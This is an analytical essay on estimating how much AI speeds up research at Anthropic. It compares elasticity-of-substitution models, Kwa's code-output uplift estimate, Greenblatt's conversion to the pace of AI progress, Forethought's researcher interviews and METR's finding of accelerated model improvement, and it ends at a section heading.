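Tamkin and McCrory's estimate of Claude's effect on American productivity shows how much these choices matter. Anthropic, which published the estimate in 2025, used Claude to analyze 100,000 conversations from its chat service. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long the task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. Anthropic then matched the conversations to the O\*NET list of occupational tasks.

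Claude also estimated the time shares, so both inputs to the calculation were a model's estimates. For example, it estimated that programmers spend 23 percent of their time writing and maintaining code and 15 percent analyzing and rewriting programs. Anthropic weighted each occupation by its share of the country's wages and counted no improvement for tasks that did not appear in the conversations.

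The result was a fivefold speedup on about 11 percent of the work. METR summarizes the calculation as 0.11 × ln 5, a gain of about 17 percent. Anthropic spread this gain over ten years of adoption to get 1.8 percent a year, roughly the rate at which American productivity had been growing since 2019.

This extends Hulten's theorem to a large speedup, so it assumes that *σ* is 1. With the same inputs, Amdahl's law gives 1/(0.89 + 0.11/5) = 1.10, a gain of 10 percent. At *σ* = 2 the gain would be 44 percent.

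METR's main objection is to the fivefold speedup. Each O\*NET task covers many smaller ones, and people may have shifted toward those that Claude does well. For example, one O\*NET task is to prepare "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a week on it, both before and after AI. Before AI, one hour went to memos that summarize source material, which Claude makes five times faster to write, and nine went to documents that Claude doesn't help with. The worker now spends five hours on memos, and the speedup in every conversation with Claude is fivefold. But the original mix of documents would take 9.2 hours with Claude instead of ten, a speedup of only 1.09.

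If all the work in the estimate were like this, the whole economy would do its old work about 1 percent faster, not 10 percent. The extra memos have some value, but perhaps not much, since the worker used to write so few. The example is extreme, and nobody knows how much work has shifted in this way. METR's point is that the time spent on a broad task can stay constant, as Cobb-Douglas requires, while the work within it changes almost completely.

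Anthropic notes that the estimated speedup may also be too high because Claude could not account for the time people spent checking and correcting its work after the conversation ended. Randomized trials had mostly found smaller time savings, such as 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, though often with older models. If the true saving were 40 percent, the task speedup would be 1.67, and the gain would be about 6 percent at *σ* = 1 and 5 percent under Amdahl's law, so the choice of formula would hardly matter.

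In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the estimate with a million conversations and different assumptions. Accounting for tasks that Claude fails reduced the estimated annual gain from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points. With every task counted as a success, the gain was 0.7 to 0.9 points at *σ* = 0.5 and 2.2 to 2.6 points at *σ* = 1.5.

Those values of *σ* mean something different from the ones in the table above, because Anthropic raised the speedups to the power (*σ* − 1)/*σ* instead of *σ* − 1. That is correct if workers keep spending the same hours on each task, so that a faster task yields more output. At *σ* = 0.5, Anthropic's power is −1, the same as in Amdahl's law, so its result for 0.5 is the strict-bottleneck result for workers who can rearrange their time. Someone who took 0.5 for a moderate assumption would expect strict bottlenecks to give an even smaller gain, and would put the lower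 end of the range too low.

### The case for strict bottlenecks

Doing more of one research step often can't make up for skipping another. The researcher testing sparse attention can't learn how the model performs without training it, no matter how much code they write. A hidden bug in that code can invalidate the results even if they planned the experiment carefully.

Economic history offers some support. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, expects "weak links" to slow the growth that AI brings. He points out that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than they did in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. This rules out work in which tasks substitute very easily for one another, but not *σ* = 1. Under Cobb-Douglas (*σ* = 1), if computing had been 10 percent of the work, a 100-million-fold improvement would have raised output by a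 factor of only 6.3.

Better evidence comes from studies of industries. Baqaee and Farhi cite several that found elasticities well below 1, and sometimes close to zero, between the materials and parts businesses use, and between these and labor. Industries with slow productivity growth have also grown as a share of the economy. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that such effects took 20 percentage points off American productivity growth between 1948 and 2014. But several of these studies cover swings in the business cycle, which give firms little time to reorganize, and none measured research at an AI company.

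*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) applies the idea directly to research. Labor accounts for about two thirds of research spending, and equipment, materials and buildings for the rest. Jones uses shares of spending where Amdahl's law uses shares of time, and his main examples have strong bottlenecks equivalent to *σ* = 0.5. If everything other than labor became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times faster, compared with 1.5 times under Amdahl's law. If only half of the non-labor inputs did, the speedup would be 1.44, compared with 1.2.

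The 2.25 depends on a value of *σ* that Jones assumed rather than measured. But in his model, the overall speedup has a ceiling even with some flexibility. For any *σ* below 1, the ceiling is (1/*u*)^(1/(1−*σ*)), where *u* is the unaccelerated share. This is 1/*u* at *σ* = 0 and 1/*u*² at *σ* = 0.5, so if *u* is 10 percent, the ceilings are 10 and 100. At *σ* = 1 there is no ceiling.

Jones therefore expects a superintelligent AI to speed up some fields much more than others. It could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, but might speed it up only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much of the work. Machine learning is somewhere in between, because it involves both writing a lot of software and waiting for many runs to finish.

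### The case for flexible work

Researchers can reach a result with different mixes of meetings, plots and code. They settled on their old mix because of the time and effort each activity took, and they can change the mix when those change. Someone who used to think for a week about which of ten variants to test can now have agents code all ten. They can also try an idea on several small models instead of one large one, or build a working version instead of meeting to discuss whether it would work.

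Anthropic's output suggests that coding and other research work there have not stayed in fixed proportions. If they had, eight times as much code would have meant eight times as much research, and nobody at the company reports anything like that. Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and that AI speeds up nothing else. With strict bottlenecks, code output could then at most double. At *σ* = 0.3, an eightfold rise would require coding to become about 114 times faster and take up only 3.5 percent of researchers' time, which Kwa finds implausible. He concludes that *σ* is at least about 0.5.

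Lines of code are a poor measure for this argument. If much of the increase is wordier or barely useful code, useful code has grown by much less than eight times, and a lower *σ* would fit. Records of how much time Anthropic's researchers now spend coding would be better evidence.

Given time, people can also reorganize their work. Anthropic notes that the largest gains from electricity and computers came when businesses changed how they organized production, rather than from doing the old tasks faster. A laboratory that keeps its old review process may find that review limits everything else, but a year later it may have changed which code needs review.

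AI may not have raised output much even if work is flexible. Cunningham guesses that language models mostly speed up work that substitutes for other work, such as fact-checking, literature reviews and charts, much of which he would not otherwise do. He infers that his productivity has risen much less than his time savings suggest. With present time shares, a higher *σ* lowers the estimated speedup, so someone who believes that research is very flexible should be more skeptical of large speedups measured on today's tasks.

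### Choosing a value for a calculation

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because *σ* depends on how broadly the activities are defined. Baqaee and Farhi find that industries tend to be complements, while firms within an industry tend to be substitutes. Research is probably similar. A researcher can easily swap one way of plotting a result for another, but can't substitute plotting for training the model.

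A calculation can use a different *σ* at each level. Suppose coding takes half the week, and AI makes half of that coding ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If researchers can freely shift toward the faster kind of coding, with *σ* = 2, coding as a whole speeds up by a factor of 5.5. If they can't shift at all, it speeds up by a factor of 1.82. Treating the rest of the week as a strict bottleneck gives an overall speedup of 1.69 in the first case and 1.29 in the second. Even with more flexibility within coding, *S* can't exceed 2, because the other half of the week doesn't get any faster.

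For broad activities such as coding, running experiments and meetings, a reasonable range for *σ* is 0 to 1, with Amdahl's law at the low end. The argument from Anthropic's code makes exactly 0 unlikely, and values well above 1 would mean that researchers could make progress while running almost no experiments.

In the invented week, moving *σ* from 0 to 1 raises the overall speedup only from 1.81 to 2.22, which is less than the uncertainty in the task speedups. The choice of *σ* matters much more with stronger AI. If coding, debugging, analysis and reading all became 100 times faster while waiting and meetings stayed the same, the overall speedup would be 3.3 at *σ* = 0, 7.3 at *σ* = 0.5 and 25 at *σ* = 1.

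## A worked case: researcher uplift at Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026, Kwa used the flexible formula to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic. Researcher uplift is the factor by which everyone there would have to speed up at everything to make up for losing AI. He started from the company's own figure for code output. His note gives every step, so a reader can change an input and see how the estimate changes. The note presents his personal view, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

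In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code into the company's shared codebase per person per day as in 2021–2024. The multiple was 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic sometimes gives the baseline as 2024 and sometimes as 2021–2025, but this makes little difference because output per engineer was flat until 2025.

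The company says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. It also says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the code.

### From eight times the code to an uplift of 2.8

Kwa divides research into coding and everything else. He assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that AI speeds up only coding, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. His simplest model is Cobb-Douglas, in which the share of time spent on each stays constant.

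Suppose a researcher used to code for 20 hours a week and do other work for 20. Under Cobb-Douglas the researcher still does, so eight times the code means that coding has become eight times faster, while the amount of other work is unchanged. Writing *M* for the increase in code output and *p* for coding's old time share, the uplift is:

researcher uplift = *M*^*p* = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Amdahl's law gives only 1.78 for the same eightfold coding speedup, because it leaves out the value of the additional code. The speedup on the tasks researchers do now is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 = 4.5. The median answer in Anthropic's staff survey, about 4, is closer to 4.5 than to 2.83.

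Under strict bottlenecks, useful code could at most double, because every piece of code would need its own fixed amount of planning, analysis and discussion. That other work used to take 20 hours of a 40-hour week, and even a researcher who codes instantly has only 40 hours for it. In general, the limit is 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the week that coding used to take, so it reaches 8 only if *p* was 87.5 percent. But if eight times as many lines contain at most twice as much useful code, the increase is consistent with Amdahl's law and the uplift is at most 2.

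### Why the elasticity barely changes the result

Kwa then lets the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, vary. Most calculations of this kind start from a task speedup, and the choice of *σ* matters a great deal to them. Kwa starts from output, which depends on both the coding speedup and the time people spend coding:

*M* = coding speedup × (coding's time share now / its share before AI)

For each *σ*, he finds the coding speedup at which researchers would produce exactly eight times as much code, then calculates the uplift. The last column below shows what would happen if the coding speedup were fixed at 8 instead.

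| *σ* | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Coding's time share now | Researcher uplift | Uplift if coding were simply 8 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.18 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 2.86 | 3.66 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 5.70 |

At *σ* = 2, code is a good substitute for other work, so researchers move most of their week into coding. They spend 1.66 times as many hours coding as before, so each hour has to yield only 4.8 times as much code to produce the eightfold rise. At *σ* = 0.5, they cut coding from 20 hours to about 7, so coding must have become 23 times faster to produce the same rise, but they also have 13 more hours for everything else. A higher *σ* makes a given coding speedup more valuable but implies a smaller speedup behind the eightfold rise,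 and these two effects nearly cancel.

The cancellation is so close partly by coincidence. Near *σ* = 1, the proportional change in uplift for a small change in *σ* is approximately:

*p*(1 − *p*) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (change in *σ*)

The bracket is zero when ln *M* = 2, or *M* = *e*² ≈ 7.4, which is very close to Anthropic's figure of 8. If code output had risen 20-fold, the uplift would be 3.4 at *σ* = 0.5 and 6.0 at *σ* = 2. If it had risen fourfold, the uplift would be 2.1 at *σ* = 0.5 and 1.9 at *σ* = 2. Kwa recommends starting with code output rather than coding speed because the way people reallocate their time reflects how much the code is worth to them. This is reasonable as long as they reallocate their time well.

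### The assumed coding share

The coding share matters far more than *σ*, but Kwa held it at 50 percent throughout. That figure is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, not a measurement, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary the share.

With everything else unchanged, a coding share of 30 percent gives an uplift of 1.87, 40 percent gives 2.30 and 70 percent gives 4.29. Each additional ten percentage points of coding share multiplies the uplift by 8^0.1, or 1.23. The uplift is exactly 2 if coding took a third of the week. At a coding share of 30 percent, varying *σ* from 0.5 to 2 keeps the uplift between 1.78 and 1.87.

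The time-use evidence doesn't narrow the estimate much. The range of 20 to 60 percent for coding and debugging together gives uplifts from 1.5 to 3.5. The 23 to 35 percent that Meyer and colleagues recorded for software developers gives 1.6 to 2.1. Those developers spent a lot of time on email and other office work, and a researcher at Anthropic in 2024 may have coded for more of the week. But people can also overestimate how much they code. An error as large as the one Beller and colleagues found in developers' estimates of their testing time would lower Kwa's 2.83 to about 1.8.

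The coding share should include debugging, since code is debugged before it is merged. It should also be for the same people whose code was counted. Anthropic's figure covers everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, including product and infrastructure engineers, while the 50 percent coding share was meant for researchers. If output rose eightfold among engineers but only fourfold among researchers, Kwa's formula would give the researchers an uplift of 2.

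The eightfold figure is also a mean, and a few people with many agents could account for much of it. Suppose a quarter of contributors merge 26 times as much code as before and the rest merge twice as much. The mean increase is still 8, but the individual uplifts are 5.1 and 1.4, so the average uplift across contributors is 2.3 instead of 2.83. The average is lower because each further increase in one person's code adds less to that person's research.

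Kwa thought it unlikely that a changing pool of contributors had produced the rise. If salespeople had started to write code, for instance, they would probably have lowered the average. Later evidence from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) supports his view. The study followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

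### Code of unequal value

AI probably speeds up writing a throwaway plotting script more than changing the program that trains the company's next model, so Kwa splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes. He assumes the two are hard to substitute for each other (*σ* = 0.5) and that the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. He still uses Cobb-Douglas to combine coding with other work.

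If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code, then to write eight times as many lines in total, they must become 22.6 times faster at writing low-stakes code and 2.8 times faster at writing high-stakes code. They now spend only about a quarter of their coding time on low-stakes code, because they can produce plenty of it quickly. They write about 12 times as much low-stakes code and 4 times as much high-stakes code, which averages to 8. The total value of the code rises only about 6.2-fold, and the square root of 6.2 is 2.49.

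| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speedup, low-stakes | Speedup, high-stakes | Kwa's uplift | Uplift with consistent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 | 2.76 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 | 2.62 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 | 2.40 |

The last column corrects a small inconsistency. If researchers divided their coding time sensibly before AI, their old time shares determine how much weight each kind of code should get. The formula for value in the appendix to Kwa's note uses weights that match those shares only when the two shares are equal. With matching weights, the range is 2.40 to 2.76 instead of 2.33 to 2.66, and the uplift falls as the low-stakes share gets smaller. His conclusion that the uplift is between 2 and 2.83 still holds. Kwa cautions that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

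Kwa considers only cases where low-stakes code took up 30 to 90 percent of researchers' coding time. A lower share would require AI to speed up low-stakes coding more than 45-fold, and a higher one would mean that researchers at a frontier company had spent almost no coding time on anything important.

### Longer code and code that barely matters

AI may also write more lines to do the same thing. There is some evidence of this from the ten programmers in METR's early 2025 trial who completed tasks both with and without AI. They added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. His model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

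He doubts that wordiness accounts for more than about a factor of two. He thinks AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the baseline, and that the newer models are not much wordier than the ones they replaced. If so, most of the later rise from 2.5 to 8 times the baseline has some other cause. Even if all of the first 2.5-fold rise came from wordiness, a 3.2-fold rise would remain, for an uplift of 1.8. The weak point of this argument is that code can get wordier without any change in the model, because nobody asks agents to shorten their code when they produce it faster than anyone can read it.

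Other code does something new but contributes little to research. Anthropic gives an example of work that people would not have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in the company's API, the service through which customers' programs use Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were presumably useful, but nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time. They also made the service more reliable for customers, which doesn't necessarily speed up research.

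Kwa reasons that because he and his colleagues usually get less than a 25-fold speedup on such code, each hour it would have taken by hand is worth at least 4 percent of an ordinary hour, if they use their time well. With a limit that low, much of the code could still be nearly worthless.

The formula already partly accounts for this, since each additional piece of code adds less than the one before. A further discount is justified only if people write more marginal code than the formula predicts. They might do so because they enjoy it, or because managing agents has created new work. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic's employees now build tools to keep track of what their agents are doing, because they can't read all the output. These tools add to the code count, but many are overhead.

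Badly allocated time can distort the estimate more than padding does. Suppose researchers used to code for half the week, coding has become five times faster, and they now code for 80 percent of the week because it is fun. They produce 5 × 0.8/0.5 = 8 times as much code and 0.4 times as much of everything else. Under Cobb-Douglas their work is worth √(8 × 0.4) = 1.79 times as much as before. If they had kept coding to half the week, it would be worth √5 = 2.24 times as much. Records of code output and working time would look the same if the extra coding were a sensible choice. Kwa's method assumes that it was, which gives a *σ* of a little under 2 and an uplift of about 2.9.

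Kwa expects such poor choices to have a secondary influence on code output, though he thinks the problem gets worse as uplift grows. The 2.83 estimate could also be too low. It assumes that AI helps only with coding, and if the rest of the work also goes 1.3 times faster, the uplift rises to 3.22. And if code output kept growing exponentially during the second quarter, it would have been more than ten times the baseline by the end of June.

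His own conclusion is that coding agents alone probably more than doubled researchers' output, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

### Rush's objection and Greenblatt's lower estimate

Nate Rush, a colleague whose comment Kwa includes in the note, agrees that a twofold uplift for an individual researcher is plausible. But Rush thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of a single metric, and gives more weight to the limitations. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and very low-value code roughly doubles the total, the true rise is closer to 2.5-fold than 8-fold. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about which population the figure covers.

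At a coding share of 50 percent, a 2.5-fold rise gives an uplift of 1.58, close to what Ryan Greenblatt had guessed three months earlier. In the April post that Redwood Research published, he put researcher uplift at Anthropic at about 1.55 and uplift for research engineering alone at about 1.75. He described the guess as low-confidence and imprecise.

Greenblatt's main stated reason for the 1.55 is his belief that Anthropic employees who are reasonably well informed and have thought about the question in some detail put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. He did not derive it from output or time shares. He gave the company's survey little weight because almost nothing about its method was public at the time. Informed judgment may well be better than a quick poll, but outsiders can't check it or tell how much of his estimate came from the employees' views and how much from his own.

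The table shows how the two disputed inputs combine, using the Cobb-Douglas formula.

| True rise in useful code | Coding share 30% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Rush's discounts) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 4.4-fold (wordiness only) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 8-fold (no discount) | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

Greenblatt's 1.55 therefore doesn't conflict with Anthropic's code figure. A 4.4-fold rise and a coding share of 30 percent would produce it, and neither is extreme. For the uplift to exceed 2, either the coding share must be about half or more, or nearly all of the extra code must be useful, unless AI also helps a good deal with the rest of the work. AI may well have been helping that much by the spring of 2026. For the second quarter, an uplift anywhere from about 1.5 to 3 seems defensible.

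### Estimates from the autumn

Later estimates are higher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Labor is only one input to that progress, so Cotra argues that labor must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, perhaps 4 to 9. Since faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries faster, the uplift needed to explain this pace may by now be about 10. Cotra calls this very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models.

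Some of the gap between 2.5 and 10 is due to the date. If code output kept growing by 38 percent a quarter, as it did from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, it would reach about 15 times the baseline by the last quarter. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of 3.9, slightly below the bottom of Cotra's range. To reach 10, everything other than coding would also have to go about 6.6 times faster. Agents can now do a lot of analysis and planning, but a speedup that large across meetings, discussion and choosing experiments would be a much bigger change than anything the code figures show. It seems more likely that the uplift is below 10, or that labor and computing power combine differently than Cotra assumes.

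Greenblatt's April figure now looks low for the end of the year. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's result is well above that range, though not all of the acceleration is due to AI. The result doesn't show that Greenblatt was wrong about April.

METR also tried a more direct method in a pilot experiment, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

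Everyone worked on the same task, so wordy code and unnecessary side projects couldn't inflate the result. But the result compares one AI model with another and covers a single coding task with a clear score, the kind of work where AI tends to do best. Anthropic's code output per person rose 3.2-fold between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while its staff moved from Opus models to Mythos Preview. If the models improved over those months by roughly as much as METR measured, faster coding explains only part of that rise. The rest could be longer code, more hours spent on coding, or more agents running at once.

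### The internal data that would decide between them

Anthropic could narrow the range considerably with records it probably has. The most important input is the share of time researchers spent coding in 2024, and calendars and code histories from that year would give a better estimate of it than asking people in 2026. Comparing that share with the current one, measured by a time study, would then give an estimate of *σ*, as long as researchers divide their time well.

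To measure wordiness, the company could sample human-written code from 2024 and AI-written code from 2026, and have a model delete every line it can without changing what the programs do. If a third of the human code and two thirds of the AI code disappear, the AI code is twice as wordy. Research code and product code would need separate samples, because people tend to clean up code they will have to maintain.

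The value of the code is harder to establish. Anthropic could take a random sample of merged changes, ask the people who made them whether they would have made each one by hand, and check how many of the research tools in the sample are still in use three months later. Breaking down the eightfold rise by role would show how much of it comes from researchers, and medians would show whether it depends on a few people.

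Redwood Research published Greenblatt's suggestions for a better survey. He would survey employees who understand exactly how the notions of uplift differ and are interested in forecasting AI, even though they would not be a representative sample. He would also like the company to state its own estimate. Ideally, an outside organization would run the survey the same way at every AI company.

Mowshowitz reports that METR's staff saw Anthropic's internal analyses of how much AI speeds up the company's work when they assessed it in the autumn. But METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, even by people who had seen it.

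## From researcher uplift to the pace of AI progress

If everyone at an AI company worked twice as fast, its models would probably not improve twice as fast. Faster work doesn't give the company more processors. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that computing power is only useful if researchers have ideas worth testing. Part of the improvement from one model to the next also comes from training on more processors, which faster researchers do little to speed up.

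### Greenblatt's conversion

In the April 2026 post that Redwood Research published, Greenblatt estimated how much a given researcher uplift would speed up AI progress. He first considers algorithmic progress, meaning better methods as opposed to bigger training runs:

algorithmic progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor is the researcher uplift, and compute is the factor by which experiment compute has grown. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. If researchers become 4 times as fast with the same experiment compute, algorithmic progress is 4^0.55 = 2.14 times as fast.

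Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which keep growing at their old pace:

AI progress = (2/3 × 2.14) + (1/3 × 1) = 1.76

He estimates this at about 1.75. The labor exponent is his own guess, and he also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much faster AI progress would be with each exponent.

| Researcher uplift | Labor exponent 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
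|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| 2.83 | 1.24 | 1.51 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 2.70 | 3.67 |

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires an uplift of 5.3 with Greenblatt's preferred exponent, 3.7 with an exponent of 0.7, and 21 with 0.3. Kwa uses the same formula but gets a lower requirement, 3.52, because he calculates the uplift needed to double algorithmic progress alone. His uplift of 2.83 makes algorithmic progress 1.77 times as fast, but AI progress as a whole only 1.5 times as fast.

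Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview estimated that doubling overall progress would take a much higher uplift, about ten times what the company observed. That would be about 40 if the observed figure was the 4 from its survey. Greenblatt was very skeptical, and noted that even the AI Futures Project's model requires only about 8. In his formula, an uplift of 40 would double progress only if the labor exponent were about 0.25, which is below the range he considers plausible. He suggested that the survey might mostly have captured impressions, in which case the company could have meant that the survey answer, rather than the true uplift, would have to reach 40.

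The conversion describes progress at one moment and doesn't account for discoveries getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about 30-fold. The conversion also assumes that labor can make up for scarce compute fairly easily, with an elasticity of 1. A lower elasticity matters more here than within a researcher's week, because people can move hours from coding to analysis but can't turn them into processors. With an elasticity of 0.5, the first step becomes a harmonic average, 1/(0.55/4 + 0.45) = 1.70. Even with infinitely fast researchers, algorithmic progress would then be only 2.2 times as fast and AI progress 1.8 times as fast.

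### Counting the wait for experiments twice

Greenblatt's labor term covers people's work, such as coding, thinking, writing and meetings. An overall speedup from Amdahl's law may also include hours spent waiting for runs. The researcher in the invented week waited six hours out of 40 and had an overall speedup of 1.81. Using 1.81 in the conversion therefore counts the shortage of compute twice, first as hours that AI can't shorten and then through the exponent on compute.

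Leaving the waiting out of the labor speedup avoids this error. The researcher's other work took 34 hours before AI and takes 16.1 hours with it, a speedup of 2.12. The conversion then gives 1.34 times the progress, compared with 1.26 using the original figure. The error grows as AI gets better. If coding, debugging, analysis and reading all became 100 times faster, the labor speedup would be 5.4 without the waiting and 3.3 with it, which convert to 2.0 and 1.6 times the progress.

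Hours spent launching and monitoring runs should be counted, since they are labor. An estimate of a single project's calendar time should instead include the waiting and leave out the compute factor. Survey answers can also lead to double counting. An employee who reports finishing projects twice as fast has already allowed for the queue for processors, so converting that answer to a pace of AI progress would count the queue twice.

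### Forethought's interviews with five researchers

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how fast research would go if their company replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would increase labor 900-fold. Computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on separate processors.

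Most of the five said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for processors. The five gave widely varying estimates.

| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | Time for longer periods of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 5 years in 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps much more | 60 years in 3 |
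| 4 | 10 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 |

Forethought summarizes the overall range as 2 to 20 times faster. In Greenblatt's conversion, 900 times the labor would produce those speedups with labor exponents of about 0.13 and 0.5, both lower than his 0.55. The comparison is rough because thirty copies of a researcher get less done than one researcher working 30 times as fast, and because the estimates cover years in which discoveries would get harder.

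The researchers disagreed most about how much more they could learn from the same processors. Researcher 5 thought that eliminating all bugs would speed up experiments by 5 percent, while researchers 3 and 4 said 2 to 5 times. They disagreed partly because "bug" could mean only a coding error, or could also include running an experiment and then realizing that the question was misguided. Researcher 5 estimated a 5 percent gain from better allocation of people and processors, while researcher 3 estimated a gain of 10 to 100 times.

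Abundant labor would help small experiments more than large ones, because small experiments usually take longer to code than to run. A company could therefore run many more of them, but some methods work only at large scale. One researcher cited training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. Similarly, a team testing sparse attention could learn a lot from a hundred small models but still need a large run to find out whether it works in the company's main model.

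Forethought found the five through its professional contacts and thinks they are representative of people who expect fairly fast progress. The five were also predicting the effects of systems that did not exist. Since then, companies have begun to report how much AI is speeding up their progress.

### Anthropic's reports from April to November 2026

Anthropic stated in April 2026 that the acceleration it was seeing from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling. A researcher uplift between 1.5 and 3 fits this, since Greenblatt's conversion turns it into progress at about 1.2 to 1.6 times the pace without AI. The survey's figure of 4 fits less well, because it converts to 1.76, which is not far short of 2. This is a weak check because Anthropic did not publish how it measured its overall pace.

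Anthropic's statements then moved closer to a speedup of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a public Anthropic report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. A private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

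In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that this requires capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold, because METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

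METR's staff reached that finding over 11 weeks by studying internal data on models, staffing and computing power and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI.

Greenblatt's conversion can also run backwards, from observed progress to researcher uplift. The results depend heavily on which version of METR's finding goes in.

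| Version of the finding | Speedup in progress due to AI | Implied researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Central estimate, with 80% due to AI | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Central estimate, all due to AI | 2 | 5.3 |
| Highest result, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks | 2.9 | 12 |

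Tadepalli argues that the share due to AI is less than half. With training compute ruled out, experiment compute remains as another possible cause, and a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy more processors for them. If labor and experiment compute both double, algorithmic progress doubles with a researcher uplift of 2 instead of 3.5. If AI accounts for half of METR's central estimate, the implied uplift is about 2.8. This argument infers Anthropic's purchases from its incentives, without a record of what it bought. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, but only growth beyond the earlier trend can explain an acceleration.

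The timing suggests another cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, before AI agents could help much with research. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

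Some of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment might distinguish these explanations. METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025 than they do now, so it agrees with nostalgebraist about how the acceleration began but not about why it has continued.

### Public discoveries and Google DeepMind

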